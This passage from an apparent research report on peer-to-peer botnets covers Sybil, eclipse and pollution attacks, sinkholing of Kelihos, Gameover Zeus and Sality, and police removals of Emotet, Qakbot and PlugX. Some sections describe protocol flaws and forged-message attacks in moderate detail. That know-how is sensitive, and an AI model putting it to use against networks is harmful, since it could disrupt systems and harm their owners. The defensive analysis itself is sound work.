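In the example, A's list ends up containing the same sinkhole twice. A real bot would accept that only if the two entries looked like different members. Posing as many members at once is called a Sybil attack. Douceur proved the main theoretical result about it in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), before Storm appeared. Without a central authority to vouch for identities, one participant in a network of strangers can always pass as several, except under conditions that no large network could meet.

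In the proof, one way a member could check newcomers is to test them directly. Two identities can prove that they are separate machines only by doing something a single machine could not. For example, the member could send each identity a random number *y* and demand, within a time limit, two values *x* and *z* such that a scrambling function applied to *x*, *y* and *z* gives a result ending in *n* zeros. An identity can find these values only by trial and error, which takes a number of attempts proportional to 2ⁿ⁻¹, but the member can check them by applying the function once. However, a machine with ρ times the resources of the weakest honest member can solve ρ puzzles in the time allowed, so a server 200 times as powerful as the weakest bot could pass as 200 bots.

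The member must also test all the newcomers at the same time. Otherwise one machine can solve the puzzles one after another, under a new name each time, and collect any number of identities.

The alternative is to rely on other members, for instance by accepting any newcomer that *q* existing members vouch for. But *q* false members can then vouch for as many others as they like. Even one weak machine can obtain many identities if the honest members do not coordinate their tests. The machine divides the honest members into groups of *q* and presents a different identity to each group in turn, and each group vouches for the identity it tested. With 1,000 honest members and *q* = 10, the machine gets 100 identities.

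Douceur was concerned with protecting legitimate networks from cheats, but in a botnet the defenders are the cheats and the operator has to keep them out. Sality's scores are a direct test of the kind Douceur analyses, but they are easy to pass because answering a bot correctly every 40 minutes takes little computing power.

Limits based on internet addresses have been more of an obstacle. Sality bots allow one entry per address on their peer lists, and Gameover Zeus bots allow one per block of 4,096 neighbouring addresses. A defender who wants many identities therefore needs many addresses, preferably scattered ones. This is consistent with Douceur's result. Douceur points out that a system that identifies machines by their internet addresses already relies on a central authority, namely the organisations that assign the addresses.

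Of the six botnet families that Andriesse and colleagues compared, only Storm had no such limit. Holz and colleagues created nearly 17 million (2²⁴) identities on its networks from a single computer. They spread these evenly over the range of possible identifiers and sent greetings to the real members, which added the false ones to their contacts. When a bot's search reached a false member, that member replied with the addresses of other false members closer to the key. The bot appeared to be getting closer to the key, and it eventually sent its request to one of the false members, which recorded it.

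### Hiding Storm's messages

Holz and colleagues next tried to stop Storm's bots from finding the operator's entries. They began with an eclipse attack, which is a Sybil attack concentrated on one part of the network. They surrounded one key with false members whose identifiers were closer to it than those of any real machine, to attract every search for that key. This had worked on KAD, a similar file-sharing network. It failed on Overnet and Stormnet because they stored copies of an entry on machines all over the range of identifiers, so some searches still reached a machine that had the real entry.

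Flooding the key with false entries, which the researchers called pollution, worked better. They repeatedly crawled the network and sent large numbers of false files, published under the key, to every machine whose identifier began with the same four binary digits as the key, about one-sixteenth of the range. Each round took about five seconds and tried about 2,200 machines, of which about 400 accepted the files. An ordinary search starts near the key and stops once it has enough results, so it filled up with false ones before reaching the genuine copies stored farther away.

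To measure the effect, Holz and colleagues searched for the key from a second computer on a different network. Within minutes, Storm's entries almost vanished from the results of a standard Overnet search, but they returned when the flooding stopped. A second search program, which queried every machine on the network, found the entries throughout because the flooding did not reach the distant copies.

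Holz and colleagues conclude that polluting all of Storm's keys would disrupt its communication. That seems plausible, but the published test covered one key, and in October 2007 Storm was using about 1,000 keys a day. The attack also had to run continuously, and Storm's author could have countered it with a more thorough search, though this would have created much more traffic. In *Sybil attacks as a mitigation strategy against the Storm botnet*, Davis, Fernandez and colleagues (2008) simulated filling the bots' peer lists with false members instead. The false members have to stay online and follow the protocol to keep their places, but they can ignore the operator's orders, so defenders would not have to send spam.

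The literature on this experiment is confusing. Rossow and colleagues credit Holz and colleagues with a successful eclipse attack, but the Holz paper says the attack failed. Enright and colleagues use "Eclipse attack" for the flooding and "Sybil attack" for surrounding a key with false members.

Rossow and colleagues class attacks on message content as poisoning, separate from peer-list poisoning, which changes the addresses that bots hold. Poisoning can spread fake commands as well as hide real ones. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Sybil Attacks Against Peer-to-Peer Botnets* (Verigin, 2013) describes false members that hand fake commands to bots, which then pass them on to one another. Signing commands prevents this. Encryption did not help the operators much, because every bot has to contain what it needs to decrypt its messages, and researchers could extract it.

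### Four botnets under test

In 2012 Rossow and colleagues built working sinkholing attacks against the four families that were still active, and tested them on the live networks without carrying out a full takedown. They divided the task into adding sinkholes to the bots' peer lists, removing the genuine entries, and keeping the bots from reaching any backup channel.

Kelihos was the easiest to break up. Its bots accepted peer lists they had not requested and preferred recent addresses to old ones, so a defender could replace a bot's whole list at once. The bots tried their backup channels only if none of their peers answered, so sinkholes that replied promptly kept them off those channels. Defenders mainly had to keep up with the operators' frequent changes to the encryption and the protocol.

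ZeroAccess bots announced themselves constantly, and a new entry on a routable bot's list usually lasted only a few seconds before another replaced it. Each bot kept the 256 entries with the latest timestamps, so defenders could push out the real entries with a list of false ones that had very recent timestamps. Announcements could not reach bots behind routers, so false entries that spread to those bots were difficult to dislodge. ZeroAccess was among the longest-lived of these botnets, so a long life is not good evidence that a botnet is hard to break up.

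Gameover Zeus bots with fewer than 50 peers added any machine that contacted them. If a message carried the identifier of a machine already on a bot's peer list, the bot replaced that machine's address with the sender's. Defenders could therefore send messages under the identifiers of a bot's existing peers and redirect those entries to a sinkhole. The backup channel was harder to deal with. A sinkhole could imitate every part of the protocol except producing a new file signed by the operator, so unless defenders also closed the backup channel, they would have had about a week before the bots turned to it.

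**Sality** had no backup channel. The researchers' sinkholes followed the protocol strictly, earned high scores and spread to many bots behind routers, but the scoring also protected the established super peers. Rossow and colleagues found a flaw in the message a machine uses to announce itself. If they sent a bot this message with the forged address of an existing super peer and a different port number, the bot changed the port in its entry for that peer, which made the entry useless. Each message disabled only one entry, the sender had to know which address to forge, and the attack worked only on routable bots. Even a successful attack might not have lasted, because Sality existed to install other malware, and one of those programs could have restored the connection.

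Rossow and colleagues found that every real botnet they examined, even Gameover Zeus and Sality, was vulnerable to at least one of their methods. They also suggest approaches that do not alter the peer lists. Defenders could feed Gameover Zeus large amounts of false banking data until the stolen data was no longer worth buying or using. They could exploit flaws in the bot program to remove it remotely, though Rossow and colleagues say most people in 2012 considered this unethical because it might damage the victims' computers. Police could also seize the equipment on which the operator prepares commands and use it to order the bots to clean up the infected machines.

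## What happened when peer-to-peer botnets were taken down?

Rossow and colleagues tested their attacks on live botnets without trying to take any of them down. Other teams have attempted full takedowns, and this section covers four botnets: Kelihos, Gameover Zeus, Sality and Glassworm. Most of the published accounts come from companies that took part and had an interest in presenting the result as a success. CrowdStrike joined five of the six operations described here. The field is also small. Brett Stone-Gross and Tillmann Werner, who both worked on takedowns, co-wrote the study by Rossow and colleagues, so even the academic literature is not fully independent.

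### Kelihos

Kelihos appeared in late 2010, shortly after defenders had dismantled Waledac, an earlier botnet with the same operator. *Waledac Kelihos Botnet Takeover, Detection and Protection* (Stone-Gross, 2012) describes Kelihos as a network with three layers. The controllers' servers sent commands to a middle layer of infected machines, which relayed the commands to one another and to a bottom layer. The bottom layer sent spam, collected passwords and stole Bitcoin wallets.

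In September 2011 Microsoft and the security company Kaspersky took over an early version of the Kelihos botnet, which had an estimated 40,000 bots. Six months later a new version was running with a slightly different protocol. On 21 March 2012 Dell SecureWorks, CrowdStrike, Kaspersky and the Honeynet Project, a research group, attacked the new version. They had found flaws that let them put false entries on the bots' peer lists, which held up to 250 addresses each. The bots passed the false entries to one another until no genuine ones were left, and then reported to a sinkhole, a server the defenders controlled.

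Over the following week the sinkhole logged 118,000 bot identifiers and 430,000 internet addresses, but on average only 13,855 bots were online in any hour. The identifiers are the better guide to the botnet's total size, because a computer's address can change and the same bot can then be counted more than once. In the first few hours there were more identifiers than addresses, because several infected computers in one building can share an address. Stone-Gross compares the 118,000 with a figure of 40,000 for September 2011. On those figures the botnet almost tripled after its first takedown, but he does not say how the earlier figure was obtained.

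The operator could replace lost machines quickly because he could pay other people to infect new ones. Stone-Gross found Kelihos spreading through schemes that pay criminals for each installation. The takeover did not affect these schemes. Of 42 antivirus programs that scanned two Kelihos samples, only 13 detected one and 15 detected the other. According to CrowdStrike's *Inside the Takedown of ZOMBIE SPIDER and the Kelihos Botnet*, the operator rebuilt the botnet after every takedown and made it more robust each time. The company calls the version that appeared in the summer of 2013, less than three years after the first, the fifth generation.

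That version lasted almost four years, and CrowdStrike estimated its size at 50,000 to 75,000 infected machines. Its operator, Peter Levashov, rented it to other criminals, who used it to deliver spam, ransomware and programs that steal bank passwords. In 2017 police arrested Levashov, and CrowdStrike helped law enforcement poison the bots' peer lists so the machines could contact only a sinkhole. Within days CrowdStrike had counted 50,541 infections there, close to the bottom of its estimate.

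Levashov pleaded guilty in 2018, and Kelihos did not return. Stone-Gross had noted in 2012 that Kelihos shared code and structure with Storm, the first botnet in Levashov's run of about ten years. Peer-list poisoning alone had failed to end that run in 2011 and 2012. In 2017 Levashov was arrested and lost control of his botnet at about the same time, so we cannot tell from this case what effect either would have had alone.

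### Gameover Zeus

The operation against Gameover Zeus, which police called Operation Tovar, had to shut down the peer-to-peer relay and the backup channel of generated domain names at the same time. The botnet's operators also had servers behind the network that they could use to try to regain control.

CrowdStrike's *GameOver* (2014) explains how the partners dealt with each. Analysts reverse-engineered the formula for the domain names and computed the names in advance, and the partners pointed them at sinkholes. The partners also released a peer list that spread between infected machines and kept the operators from introducing new members. Meanwhile, police took the operators' servers offline so that the operators could not respond in the first few hours.

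Leaving out any one of these steps would have been risky. Poisoning the peer lists alone would have given the partners only about a week, and the bots would have kept exchanging orders if the partners had seized only the domain names. If the operators had still had working servers, they could have sent out new signed files while the false peer list was spreading.

The takeover began on Friday 30 May 2014, after months of technical and legal preparation, and the U.S. Department of Justice announced it the following Monday. The Shadowserver Foundation (2014), a non-profit that ran infrastructure for the operation, recorded infected machines in many countries contacting its sinkholes through the seized domain names. The bots were therefore using their backup channel, and the operators could probably have regained control through it if it had been left open.

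Cutting the connection also protected people from CryptoLocker, ransomware that criminals were installing through Gameover Zeus. CryptoLocker encrypted the files on a computer and demanded about two bitcoins for the key. Before encrypting anything, it had to contact a server to set up that key, and it found the server through its own set of generated domain names. The partners computed those names too and pointed them at sinkholes. A newly infected computer could no longer get a key, so its files should have been safe. This did not help victims whose files were already encrypted, and at the time the Shadowserver Foundation knew of no way to recover those files without paying.

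The partners disagreed about how many machines they had cut off. Five days into the operation, CrowdStrike put the number at more than two million and called that a lower bound. Dell SecureWorks wrote that the botnet had compromised as many as one million computers. CrowdStrike counted several identifiers at one address as a single machine to try to exclude false members that researchers had added, but warned that there was a lot of strange traffic in the network. Two counts from 2012, one by Stone-Gross and one by Rossow and colleagues, were both below 700,000, which fits the smaller figure better.

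Tovar did not clean the infected computers. Dell SecureWorks describes cleanup as the next stage, in which the partners would pass the addresses of infected machines to internet providers and emergency response teams. The Shadowserver Foundation sent network owners free nightly reports, which marked whether each machine had contacted a sinkhole as a peer, as a proxy or through a generated domain name. It also set up a web page where people could check their own computers. In July 2014, six weeks after the operation began, the U.S. Department of Justice reported that the number of infected computers had fallen by 31 percent. About two-thirds of the victims therefore still had the program on their machines, although its operators could no longer use it.

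That same month a new strain of Gameover Zeus appeared. It had no peer-to-peer relay and depended on generated domain names, which defenders had just shown they could block. Whoever released it had gone back to a weaker design and had to start again with new victims. Evgeniy Bogachev, whom U.S. prosecutors charged as the botnet's administrator, is still at large.

### Sality

Sality kept running for twelve years after the Gameover Zeus takedown. On 31 August 2026, 23 years after the malware first appeared, CrowdStrike, the Shadowserver Foundation and police in several countries cut off both of its networks, versions 3 and 4. According to The Record's *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted*, Werner, who now works for CrowdStrike, told Reuters that the operation was the most complex botnet takeover the company had ever carried out.

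The plan used the checks that each bot ran on its peers every 40 minutes. CrowdStrike found a way to invalidate the entries for genuine super peers during these checks and replace them with sinkholes. It targeted the super peers themselves first.

CrowdStrike had to wait for machines behind routers or firewalls to contact a sinkhole during their regular checks. When one did, the sinkhole purged the genuine entries from that machine's peer list. The sinkholes have to stay online to do the same for computers that were off on 31 August.

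Meanwhile, bots could still download malware from the web addresses in the last URL packs they had received, so police acted against those addresses at the same time. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* reports that U.S. authorities seized domains in the United States and that police in Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania moved against others in Europe.

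The last pack on the version 3 network was number 25,202, up from number 147 in April 2011. If the operator numbered the packs consecutively, that is an average of more than four a day for fifteen years. A script may have issued many of them, but somebody with the secret key kept the supply going, even though the botnet could spread without help.

#### Was Sality as hard to attack as researchers had thought?

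In 2013 Rossow and colleagues judged Sality extremely resilient because its bots scored their peers, and the flaw they found worked only on bots that outsiders could contact. CrowdStrike has not published the messages it used in 2026, so it may have exploited the same flaw or a different one. Either way, it could remove genuine entries from the peer lists of machines behind routers, which the researchers could not do.

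Sality's operator could not repair flaws in the botnet's protocol, because releasing a corrected version would have split the botnet. Defenders could therefore take years to study the protocol. Machines infected with Gameover Zeus could fetch a new copy of the program from a neighbour, so its operators might have repaired a weakness within days.

Sality was also much smaller by 2026. CrowdStrike and the Shadowserver Foundation counted more than 15,000 machines still connected, whereas measurements by Rossow and colleagues in 2012 suggested several hundred thousand on the version 3 network alone. Europol put the peak at up to one million, according to The Sofia Globe's *Bulgaria takes part in global operation to disrupt Sality botnet* (2026). Sality had lost well over 90 percent of its bots before anyone took it down, presumably because people threw out old computers or cleaned them. The takedown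 shows that defenders could capture a small, old Sality network, but it is weaker evidence that they could have captured the one Rossow and colleagues studied.

*Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run* (Kapko, 2026) says that Sality infected more than 11 million devices, but The Sofia Globe's report of Europol's statement gives the figure as 11 million internet addresses. Kelihos bots used more than three addresses each in a single week, so the number of devices Sality infected over two decades could be far lower than 11 million.

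#### What stayed on the machines

The operation left Sality on every computer it cut off, along with whatever Sality had already installed. For the previous eight years, Sality had mostly installed EggJagger, a program that replaces any cryptocurrency address the user copies with one belonging to the botnet's operator. If the user doesn't notice the change, the operator receives the payment. Police in several countries worked on the botnet from 2017 onwards, but CrowdStrike's estimate of the thefts is a modest one, of at least $150,000.

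CrowdStrike warns that malware already on the machines remains active. Copies of EggJagger may therefore still be redirecting payments to the operator without further instructions. CryptoLocker, by contrast, could not encrypt files without contacting a server. Cutting off the operator stops the harm only when the malware depends on new instructions.

The Shadowserver Foundation is working with internet providers and response teams to find the owners of infected machines. This work matters beyond EggJagger because an infected machine can give attackers a foothold inside an organisation, the foundation's director, David Watson, told Reuters.

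Police announced no arrests and have not named the operator, whom CrowdStrike places in Bashkortostan, a region of Russia. Kapko reports CrowdStrike's view that nobody can recover the botnet, but according to The Record, it is unclear whether the operator will try to rebuild or replace it. The operator presumably still has the secret keys, and any bot that reached a genuine peer again would accept a new signed pack. Program files that Sality infected before the takedown also carry old peer lists. If someone runs one of these files next year, their computer will look first for the old super peers. If those are still infected, they should direct it to the sinkholes, which is another reason to keep the sinkholes online.

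### Glassworm

Glassworm used other people's decentralised systems to tell its bots where to find the operators' servers, much as Storm had used Overnet. Unlike the bots in the other three, Glassworm's did not relay orders.

The botnet targeted software developers from at least early 2025. Its operators hid malicious code in add-ons for programming tools and in packages that developers build into their own software. They then used developers' stolen credentials to plant code in more than 300 projects on GitHub, the largest site for sharing software. A single infected developer could therefore expose everyone who used that developer's work.

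Each bot had four possible routes to the operators:

- Notes attached to transactions on the Solana blockchain, a public financial ledger, gave the addresses of the current servers. Nobody can delete such a note.
- BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, has a distributed index like the one Storm used. The operators stored configuration data there under keys that every bot carried.
- Titles of events in a public Google Calendar contained disguised web paths.
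- Rented servers delivered the malware itself.

At 14:00 UTC on 26 May 2026, CrowdStrike, Google and the Shadowserver Foundation struck all four routes at once, because the operators could have used any surviving route to restore the rest. CrowdStrike says that infected machines can no longer receive instructions and now contact an address that it runs. It does not explain how it cut off the blockchain route, since it could not remove the notes from the blockchain. It gives no number of infected machines and mentions no arrests. The owners still had to find and clean the machines. There is no outside count of infections either, so the public evidence for this takedown is thinner than for any of the others.

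Malware very similar to Glassworm appeared within about two weeks. On 9 and 10 June, somebody uploaded two malicious add-ons to Open VSX, a public registry of add-ons for programming tools. They were copies of genuine but neglected add-ons, with the same names, version numbers and links, plus a hidden program. In *GlassWASM*, an analysis for the security company Socket, Edwards (2026) found that the program read the download address for its next stage from notes on the Solana blockchain. The notes used the same format as Glassworm's, with the address's length followed by the address. Edwards attributes the add-ons to Glassworm's developer with medium confidence.

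Security Point Break's *GlassWorm is Back as GlassWASM, Hiding in Open VSX Extensions* (2026) presents this as a comeback, but the dates leave that uncertain. The earliest note Edwards found is from 23 May, three days before the takedown, and another with the same address is from 4 June. The operators, or someone imitating them, may already have been preparing a second campaign that the takedown did not touch. When Edwards checked the server two days after the upload, it was not delivering any malware, and Open VSX soon removed both add-ons. The episode does not show that anyone regained control of the machines CrowdStrike had cut off.

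Activity continued into the autumn. In *Pretty Themes, Hidden Loaders*, also for Socket, Boychenko (2026) reported two malicious colour themes on 2 October. They were part of a group linked to Glassworm that had thousands of installs and had now reached Microsoft's marketplace as well as Open VSX. Install counts may overstate the number of victims. After the first wave of Glassworm, Mikaël Barbero, head of security at the foundation that runs Open VSX, said the attackers had used automated downloads to make their add-ons look popular.

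### How the takedowns compare

| Operation | Channels struck | Infection | Operator caught | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kelihos, September 2011 | Peer lists | Isolated | No | New version within six months |
| Kelihos, March 2012 | Peer lists | Isolated | No | Rebuilt; fifth generation by summer 2013 |
| Gameover Zeus, May 2014 | Peer lists, generated domains, operators' servers | Isolated; partly cleaned afterwards | No, but charged | New strain without peer-to-peer relay within two months |
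| Kelihos, 2017 | Peer lists | Isolated | Yes | None |
| Glassworm, May 2026 | Blockchain, BitTorrent index, calendar, rented servers | Isolated | No | Possible, within about two weeks |
| Sality, August 2026 | Peer lists, download addresses | Isolated | No | Unclear |

These operations all cut the machines off and left owners, internet providers and antivirus companies to remove the malware, whereas police removed Emotet themselves.

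Sinkholed machines seem to have stayed out of the operators' control, since none of the accounts describes an operator winning any back. When a botnet returned, it was a new version that had to find its own victims, who may have included some of the old ones. Having to rebuild sets a criminal back, but the Kelihos case shows that the setback can be small when other criminals sell infections by the thousand.

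Arresting the operator looks like the best way to prevent a botnet's return, but only one of the six operations included an arrest. That operation also took away his machines, so the effect of the arrest alone is unclear. Striking every Gameover Zeus channel at once did lasting damage even though the botnet's alleged administrator stayed free. The new strain dropped the feature that had made the old one so hard to disrupt.

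All four botnets had somebody who could rebuild them, so they don't show what happens when a network has no operator. Nobody would release a new version of such a network, but there would also be no line of command to cut, and its members might keep running, as the copies of EggJagger on Sality's old machines probably do.

The sample is small and biased. Half of the operations targeted the same botnet, and companies seldom publish detailed accounts of failed takedowns.

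It is also too soon to judge the outcome for Sality and Glassworm, because malware can return years after a takedown. Retadup, a worm that travels on USB sticks, lost its servers to police in 2019. In November 2026, Securelist's *The Retadup USB worm is back to spread CoffeeLoader* reported that the worm was spreading again and installing a new version of another malicious program.

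## How was Emotet removed from victims' computers, and did it stay gone?

Emotet's operators ran it through several hundred control servers arranged in tiers, so it was not a peer-to-peer botnet. Peer-to-peer designs were meant to replace that kind of structure. Emotet matters here because in 2021 police used its own update channel to shut the malware down on victims' computers, whereas the operations against Gameover Zeus and Sality only cut the infected machines off from their operators. The shutdown worked, but a new Emotet appeared ten months after the police seized the servers.

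Emotet began in 2014 as a program for stealing bank passwords. By 2021 its operators mainly sold access to infected computers, and their customers used it to install other malware such as TrickBot, another botnet program, and Ryuk, a type of ransomware. According to *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021), a joint press release by Eurojust and Europol, victims received an email with a Word document, often posing as an invoice or a shipping notice, and infected their computers by allowing the small programs inside the document to run. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* reports that in 2017 one such infection disabled a North Carolina school district's network for about two weeks and cost the district more than $1.4 million.

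### A police file in place of an update

The operation involved the Netherlands, Germany, France, Lithuania, Canada, the United States, the United Kingdom and Ukraine. It took two years to plan, according to Packet Storm's *Emotet*. On 26 January 2021, Team Cymru, a security company that helped coordinate the operation, saw the number of working servers in Emotet's first tier drop from more than 100 to zero (*Taking Down Emotet*).

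If police had stopped there, the bots would have been stranded, as Srizbi's were in 2008. But police also had access to servers higher up in the network, including two central ones that Dutch police had seized, according to Lakshmanan. The bots regularly downloaded new versions of Emotet, so police replaced the malware on the servers with their own file, and the bots fetched it at their next scheduled update.

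The file immediately changed the bots' communication settings so that they contacted servers run by Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) instead of the criminals'. It was also set to uninstall Emotet at 1 p.m. on 25 April 2021, by each computer's own clock. An early report gave the date as 25 March. Hasherezade and Segura, who analysed the file for the security company Malwarebytes, explain that the code counts months from zero, so month 3 is April.

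Once a computer had the police file, the uninstall needed no further order and would have run even if the police servers had gone offline in the meantime. Code-Red had used the same technique for its attack on the White House website.

### Why the police waited three months

SearchSecurity's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police* quotes the BKA's explanation that investigators needed to identify the infected systems to secure evidence and to let their owners clean them fully. Each computer that contacted a police server revealed its internet address. If the file had removed Emotet immediately, those contacts would have stopped before police could build a list of victims.

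Police passed information about victims to computer emergency response teams around the world. Dutch investigators had also found a database of email addresses, usernames and passwords that Emotet had stolen, and they set up a website where people could check whether their address was in it. (The legal basis for running police code on private computers is a separate matter.)

During the delay, Emotet could no longer install anything, but victims were still exposed to the programs it had already installed, which could keep working. A few days after the seizure, the Australian response team AUSCERT (2021) warned that those programs were still a threat and that the clean-up had just started.

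### What the uninstall removed

The short uninstall routine deleted the Windows service and the registry entry that started Emotet when the computer was switched on, tried unsuccessfully to move Emotet's file to a temporary folder, and ended the process. Slides by Bertram from the Frankfurt public prosecutors' office confirm that the criminals' file stayed on the computer in quarantine, where nothing would start it. Nine days before the uninstall, the BKA had published a detection rule to help owners find the file.

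The routine did not remove other malware. SecurityWeek's *Uninstall Command Completes Emotet Botnet Cleanup Operation* lists TrickBot, Ryuk and Qakbot among the programs criminals had distributed through Emotet. A computer could therefore be free of Emotet after 25 April and still be under another gang's control.

The number of computers the uninstall reached is unclear. The U.S. Department of Justice reported that investigators had found the internet addresses of about 1.6 million computers that appeared to have been infected between 1 April 2020 and 17 January 2021, including more than 45,000 in the United States. SecurityWeek wrote that the malware was being removed from roughly one million computers. The BKA said in April that it had redirected the malware on "more than 50,000 IT systems" to its own servers, about 3 percent of the Justice Department's figure.

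The largest of these figures covers nine and a half months and includes computers whose owners had cleaned or discarded them before the police file existed. The BKA's figure is closer to the number of infections that police controlled, so it better indicates what the uninstall achieved. Computers that stayed switched off while police were distributing the file would not have received it.

### Emotet's return

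A few Emotet emails still went out in the weeks after the seizure, but *Emotet Returns* (Duncan, 2021) attributes them to leftover infrastructure. By the time of the uninstall, other criminals had begun to take Emotet's place, and researchers were seeing more of two competing kinds of malware, BazarCall and IcedID.

On the evening of Sunday 14 November 2021, the security company G Data was monitoring TrickBot when the company's test systems tried to download a new version of Emotet, according to Security Affairs' *Operation Reacharound*. The research group Cisco Talos found that TrickBot's control servers were ordering infected computers to download and run it. By Monday the revived botnet was sending its own emails with malicious Word and Excel attachments.

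Emotet had spread TrickBot for years, and TrickBot had sometimes spread Emotet. A Cryptolaemus researcher told The Record that the group used to call this exchange "Operation Party Line". The police file did not remove TrickBot, so Emotet may have originally installed TrickBot on some of the computers later used to revive Emotet. Researchers did not report how many, and TrickBot had other ways to spread. Emotet's operators did not need to recover their old bots, because another gang could supply new ones.

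The people who revived Emotet seem to have wanted a business partner as well as a botnet. Trend Micro's *Bruised but Not Broken* cites the security company AdvIntel's view that the criminals behind Conti, a ransomware operation, heavily influenced Emotet's return. The control servers were probably built from scratch. NetSec.news counted at least 246 infected devices acting as control servers, and ITPro's *Emotet infrastructure has almost doubled since resurgence was confirmed* (2021) describes rapid growth.

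At first the new Emotet sent less spam than the old one had at full strength, though Cisco Talos expected the volume to rise as it infected more computers. The German cybersecurity agency says on its undated page *About Emotet Malware* that Emotet is no longer a major threat because of the takedown. The agency may have written this before Emotet returned in November 2021, in which case it doesn't describe the revived botnet. If it wrote this later, the takedown can be only part of the explanation, since Emotet had already recovered from it once. It is clearer that the operation prevented new Emotet infections for about ten months and forced the operators to start again.

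### Qakbot and its built-in shutdown command

Like Emotet, Qakbot infected computers through email, and its operators sold access to ransomware groups. Its structure was closer to a peer-to-peer network than Emotet's was. *Identification and Disruption of QakBot Infrastructure*, by the U.S. cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI, describes three tiers. The operators added a module to some infected computers to turn them into "supernodes", which relayed messages between ordinary bots and a second tier of servers. In June 2023 investigators knew of 853 active supernodes in 63 countries. The supernodes did much the same work as Sality's super peers, but a server in the third tier controlled all the bots.

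On 25 August 2023 the FBI began redirecting Qakbot's traffic through its own servers, which instructed the bots to download an uninstall file. Those servers needed a certificate that could sign messages to the bots. Secureworks researchers, who were watching the botnet at the time, infer in *Law Enforcement Takes Down Qakbot* that those running the takedown had obtained one. Signatures had prevented defenders from sending orders to Sality and Gameover Zeus, but with the certificate the FBI could sign orders that Qakbot's bots would accept as genuine.

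*QakBot Takedown Payload Analysis* (Eckardt, 2023) shows how the FBI's file shut Qakbot down. Qakbot's parts communicated through an internal channel whose name differed between computers, because the program calculated it from the computer's name, the serial number of its main disk partition and the username. The FBI's file repeated the calculation, connected to the channel and sent Qakbot's own shutdown command.

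This was enough to prevent Qakbot from starting again because of the way it hid. While running, Qakbot deleted its file from the disk and removed its startup registry entry to leave less for antivirus programs to find. It restored both only when it detected that the user was shutting down the computer. The shutdown command stopped Qakbot without restoring them, so there was nothing left to start next time. Eckardt suggests that Qakbot's developers intended the command for updates, when a new copy had to replace an old one.

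The file crashed on some older Windows computers because they lacked a Microsoft software component it needed. It also failed on computers infected with versions of Qakbot from before November 2022, which did not recognise the type of command that delivered it. Eckardt considers the surviving copies fairly harmless, since they would either find no working server or contact one that police controlled.

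#### Numbers and aftermath

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* gives a figure of more than 700,000 infected computers, including over 200,000 in the United States. That figure, which is not the number the FBI cleaned, comes from the criminals' own database of infections from July 2019 to August 2023, according to Shadowserver's *Qakbot Historical Bot Infections Special Report* (2023). The database may explain why the FBI could remove Qakbot immediately, whereas the BKA had waited three months to remove Emotet. The FBI already had a list of victims, and Shadowserver sent the data to 201 national response teams so that owners could look for other malware.

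U.S. authorities also seized about $8.6 million in cryptocurrency, but Qakbot's associates kept working. Cisco Talos linked them with moderate confidence to a campaign that began earlier in August 2023 and continued after the takedown. They were emailing ransomware and a remote-control program, which suggests that the FBI hit Qakbot's control servers but not the equipment that sent its spam.

Qakbot reappeared on 11 December 2023, when Microsoft saw a small campaign aimed at the hospitality industry. The Hacker News' *QakBot Malware* (2023) reports that the emails carried a PDF from someone posing as an IRS employee. As of late 2026, there seems to have been no large revival.

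In May 2025 U.S. prosecutors charged Rustam Gallyamov, a Russian they accuse of leading the group. The indictment, *United States of America v. Rustam Rafailevich Gallyamov* (2025), alleges that after losing the botnet, the group switched to flooding an employee's inbox with subscription emails, then posing as technical support to talk the employee into granting access to the company's network. It also lists two payments to Gallyamov in January 2025 totaling about 29 bitcoin. If these allegations are true, the group kept operating and making money after the botnet was removed.

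### PlugX, a worm without its controllers

PlugX is a program for controlling computers remotely and stealing files from them. The U.S. Department of Justice says the Chinese government paid a hacking group called Mustang Panda to develop the version described here. That version was also a worm that copied itself to any USB drive connected to an infected computer. Opening the drive on another computer could infect that computer too.

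The PlugX worm spread widely through USB drives. In *A border-hopping PlugX USB worm takes its act on the road*, Szappanos describes an outbreak in Papua New Guinea in August 2022, followed by infections in Ghana, Mongolia, Zimbabwe and Nigeria.

Every copy of this version received its commands from one internet address. By September 2023 no server was responding there, and researchers at the French security company Sekoia acquired the address for $7. Aimé and Meslay (2024), in *Unplugging PlugX*, report that their server was soon receiving about 1,000 requests a second. Over the next six months it logged more than 2.5 million internet addresses, but only 90,000 to 100,000 on any one day. Infected computers' addresses can change, which probably explains much of the gap and perhaps part of the difference between the Emotet figures.

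Of the three botnets, PlugX came closest to having no operator. Its copies kept spreading without orders, but they did not act together. Each one copied itself to USB drives and tried to contact an address that nobody was using. PlugX could still have gained a new operator. Aimé and Meslay point out that anyone who took over the address, or could intercept traffic to it, could have sent the infected machines any command.

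#### Two ways to clean a computer

The commands carried no signature, so Sekoia did not need a secret key. It considered two methods:

- **Self-deletion.** PlugX had a built-in command to delete itself. The same single reply from the server would work on every infected computer, but any infected USB drive would stay infected.
- **A cleaning program.** Six replies could install and run a program that removed PlugX from the computer and from any USB drive connected at that moment. To do this, the program had to rearrange folders and delete data on the drive, which Aimé and Meslay call very intrusive. It could not reach drives that were lying in a drawer.

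The campaign mainly used self-deletion. Sekoia built a website where each country's authorities could choose which networks to clean. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reports that 34 countries requested data on their infections and 22 expressed interest in removal, but only ten went ahead. The server sent 59,475 cleaning replies to 5,539 addresses, an average of nearly 11 each. Many addresses probably had several infected computers behind them, and some computers may have been reinfected from a USB drive.

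In the United States, the FBI tested the command to make sure it would not affect legitimate files, then used it under nine successive warrants between August 2024 and 3 January 2025. The command deleted PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware*. The FBI notified the owners through their internet providers.

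Even if the American and international figures do not overlap, they total fewer than 10,000 addresses, computers and networks, compared with at least 90,000 addresses each day before the campaign. The campaign therefore probably did not reach most infections. The published results end in January 2025, so it is unclear whether the worm has since reinfected the cleaned computers. Aimé and Meslay had warned that it was nearly unstoppable because of how it spread.

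### Isolation, removal and restoration

An infected computer can be called "cleaned" after any of three outcomes. Isolation cuts the malware off from its operator but leaves it running. Removal stops or deletes one malicious program. Restoration returns the computer to a state its owner has good reason to trust, with no other malware, no unknown accounts and no passwords that criminals still have.

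| Operation | Isolation | Removal | Restoration | Later activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
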